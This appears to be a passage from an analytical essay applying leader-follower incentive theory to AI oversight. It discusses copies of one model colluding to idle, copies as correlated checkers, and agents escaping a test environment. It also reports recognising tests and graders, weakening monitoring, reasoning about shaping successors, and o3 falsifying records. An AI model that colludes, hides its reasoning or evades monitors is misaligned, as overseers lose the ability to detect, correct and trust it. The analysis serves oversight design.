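Most results for games with several followers assume that each follower considers only deviations it could make alone. Collusion among humans is hard to sustain because each colluder can gain by betraying the others, as either subsystem could in the Groves scheme. Copies of one AI model may not have this problem, because they are likely to make the same choice in the same situation, even without communicating.

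Suppose a developer pays 4 to whichever of two agents does more work and tosses a coin if they tie. Working costs an agent 1.

| | The other agent works | The other agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 3 |
| Idle | 0 | 2 |

Each agent does better by working, whatever the other does, so two independent agents both work and earn 1 each. Two copies that expect to make the same choice both idle, because they earn 2 each if both idle and only 1 each if both work. The developer then pays 4 and gets no work. Paying each agent 1.5 for its own measured work would remove the problem, because each would earn 0.5 by working and nothing by idling, regardless of what the other did.

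Copies are also poor checks on one another, even when they don't collude. If five independent checkers each miss a certain flaw one time in five, all of them miss it about once in 3,000 cases, whereas five copies that make identical mistakes all miss it one time in five. A developer can use separately trained models as checkers, though models that learned from similar data may still miss the same flaws.

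Nobody has yet shown copies of a deployed model colluding against an overseer in this way. A group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, in the attack on Hugging Face, but agents that cooperate on an assigned task are not necessarily conspiring against the people who assigned it. The closest thing to coordination observed so far may be GLM-5.3's reasoning about how its present actions will affect its successors.

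### An easier follower than a firm

There is a good case that an AI system is easier to govern than the followers the theory was built for. A firm wants profit even before it is regulated, while present models often do what people ask without any added incentive. In Su's test, for instance, a neutral prompt was enough for most tasks. Models also seem to reason about oversight only rarely in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns, although it could count only reasoning that the models put into words.

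An AI follower's cost function can change, which breaks the assumption that it is fixed but can also help the developer. Training may be able to change what a model pursues, whereas a regulator cannot make a factory's owners care about the river. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 100 steps of 512 answers each. The model improved in areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests, and it better resisted prompts designed to give it a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models, which they attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

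A developer can also examine its follower in ways that a regulator cannot examine a firm. Højmark and colleagues, for example, gave copies of one model opposite beliefs and compared what they did. Developers can also read a model's internal activity. A monitor found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in around 5% of a sample of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed, which suggests that the representation helped produce that behaviour.

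These strong advantages suggest a different order of work from classical incentive design. A developer should first try to give the system a good objective, then inspect the system to find out whether that worked, and use rewards and penalties for any remaining problems. The developer's advantages over a regulator shrink if the system learns to recognise inspection, so the evidence on altered readings matters more than the other evidence.

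### Which assumptions fail now?

| Assumption about the follower | What depends on it | Evidence in 2026 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its objective is fixed and known | The slope of an affine rule | Fails in some training runs: appeared in o3, not in Olmo 3 | Measure again after training and retrain a fresh copy |
| It has one consistent cost function | Every best response | Doubtful across contexts; no full test | Use a separate rule for each context |
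| It cares about something the leader controls | Threats and promises | Unclear once training stops | Shape dispositions in training; limit actions |
| It cannot alter what the leader sees | Detecting deviations, random checks | Fails: models recognise tests, and agents have weakened monitoring | Put instruments out of reach and add independent ones |
| It does not act to shape later rules | Adaptive incentive design | Fails occasionally in GLM-5.3, with apparently good intent | Inspect reasoning throughout training |
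| The leader can predict its best response | Every Stackelberg solution | Fails where models find unforeseen actions | Demand less; use robust contracts |
| It does not coordinate with other followers | Equilibria among followers, relative pay | Might fail; no clear case yet | Pay each for its own work; use different models as checkers |

The seven failures are linked. A developer learns about a model's objective, consistency and plans mostly by testing it and reading its reasoning, so a model that can recognise a test or hide its reasoning could conceal the other failures. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives a model a reason to falsify records, o3's rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capabilities training and deployment, and its visible metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended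 reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.
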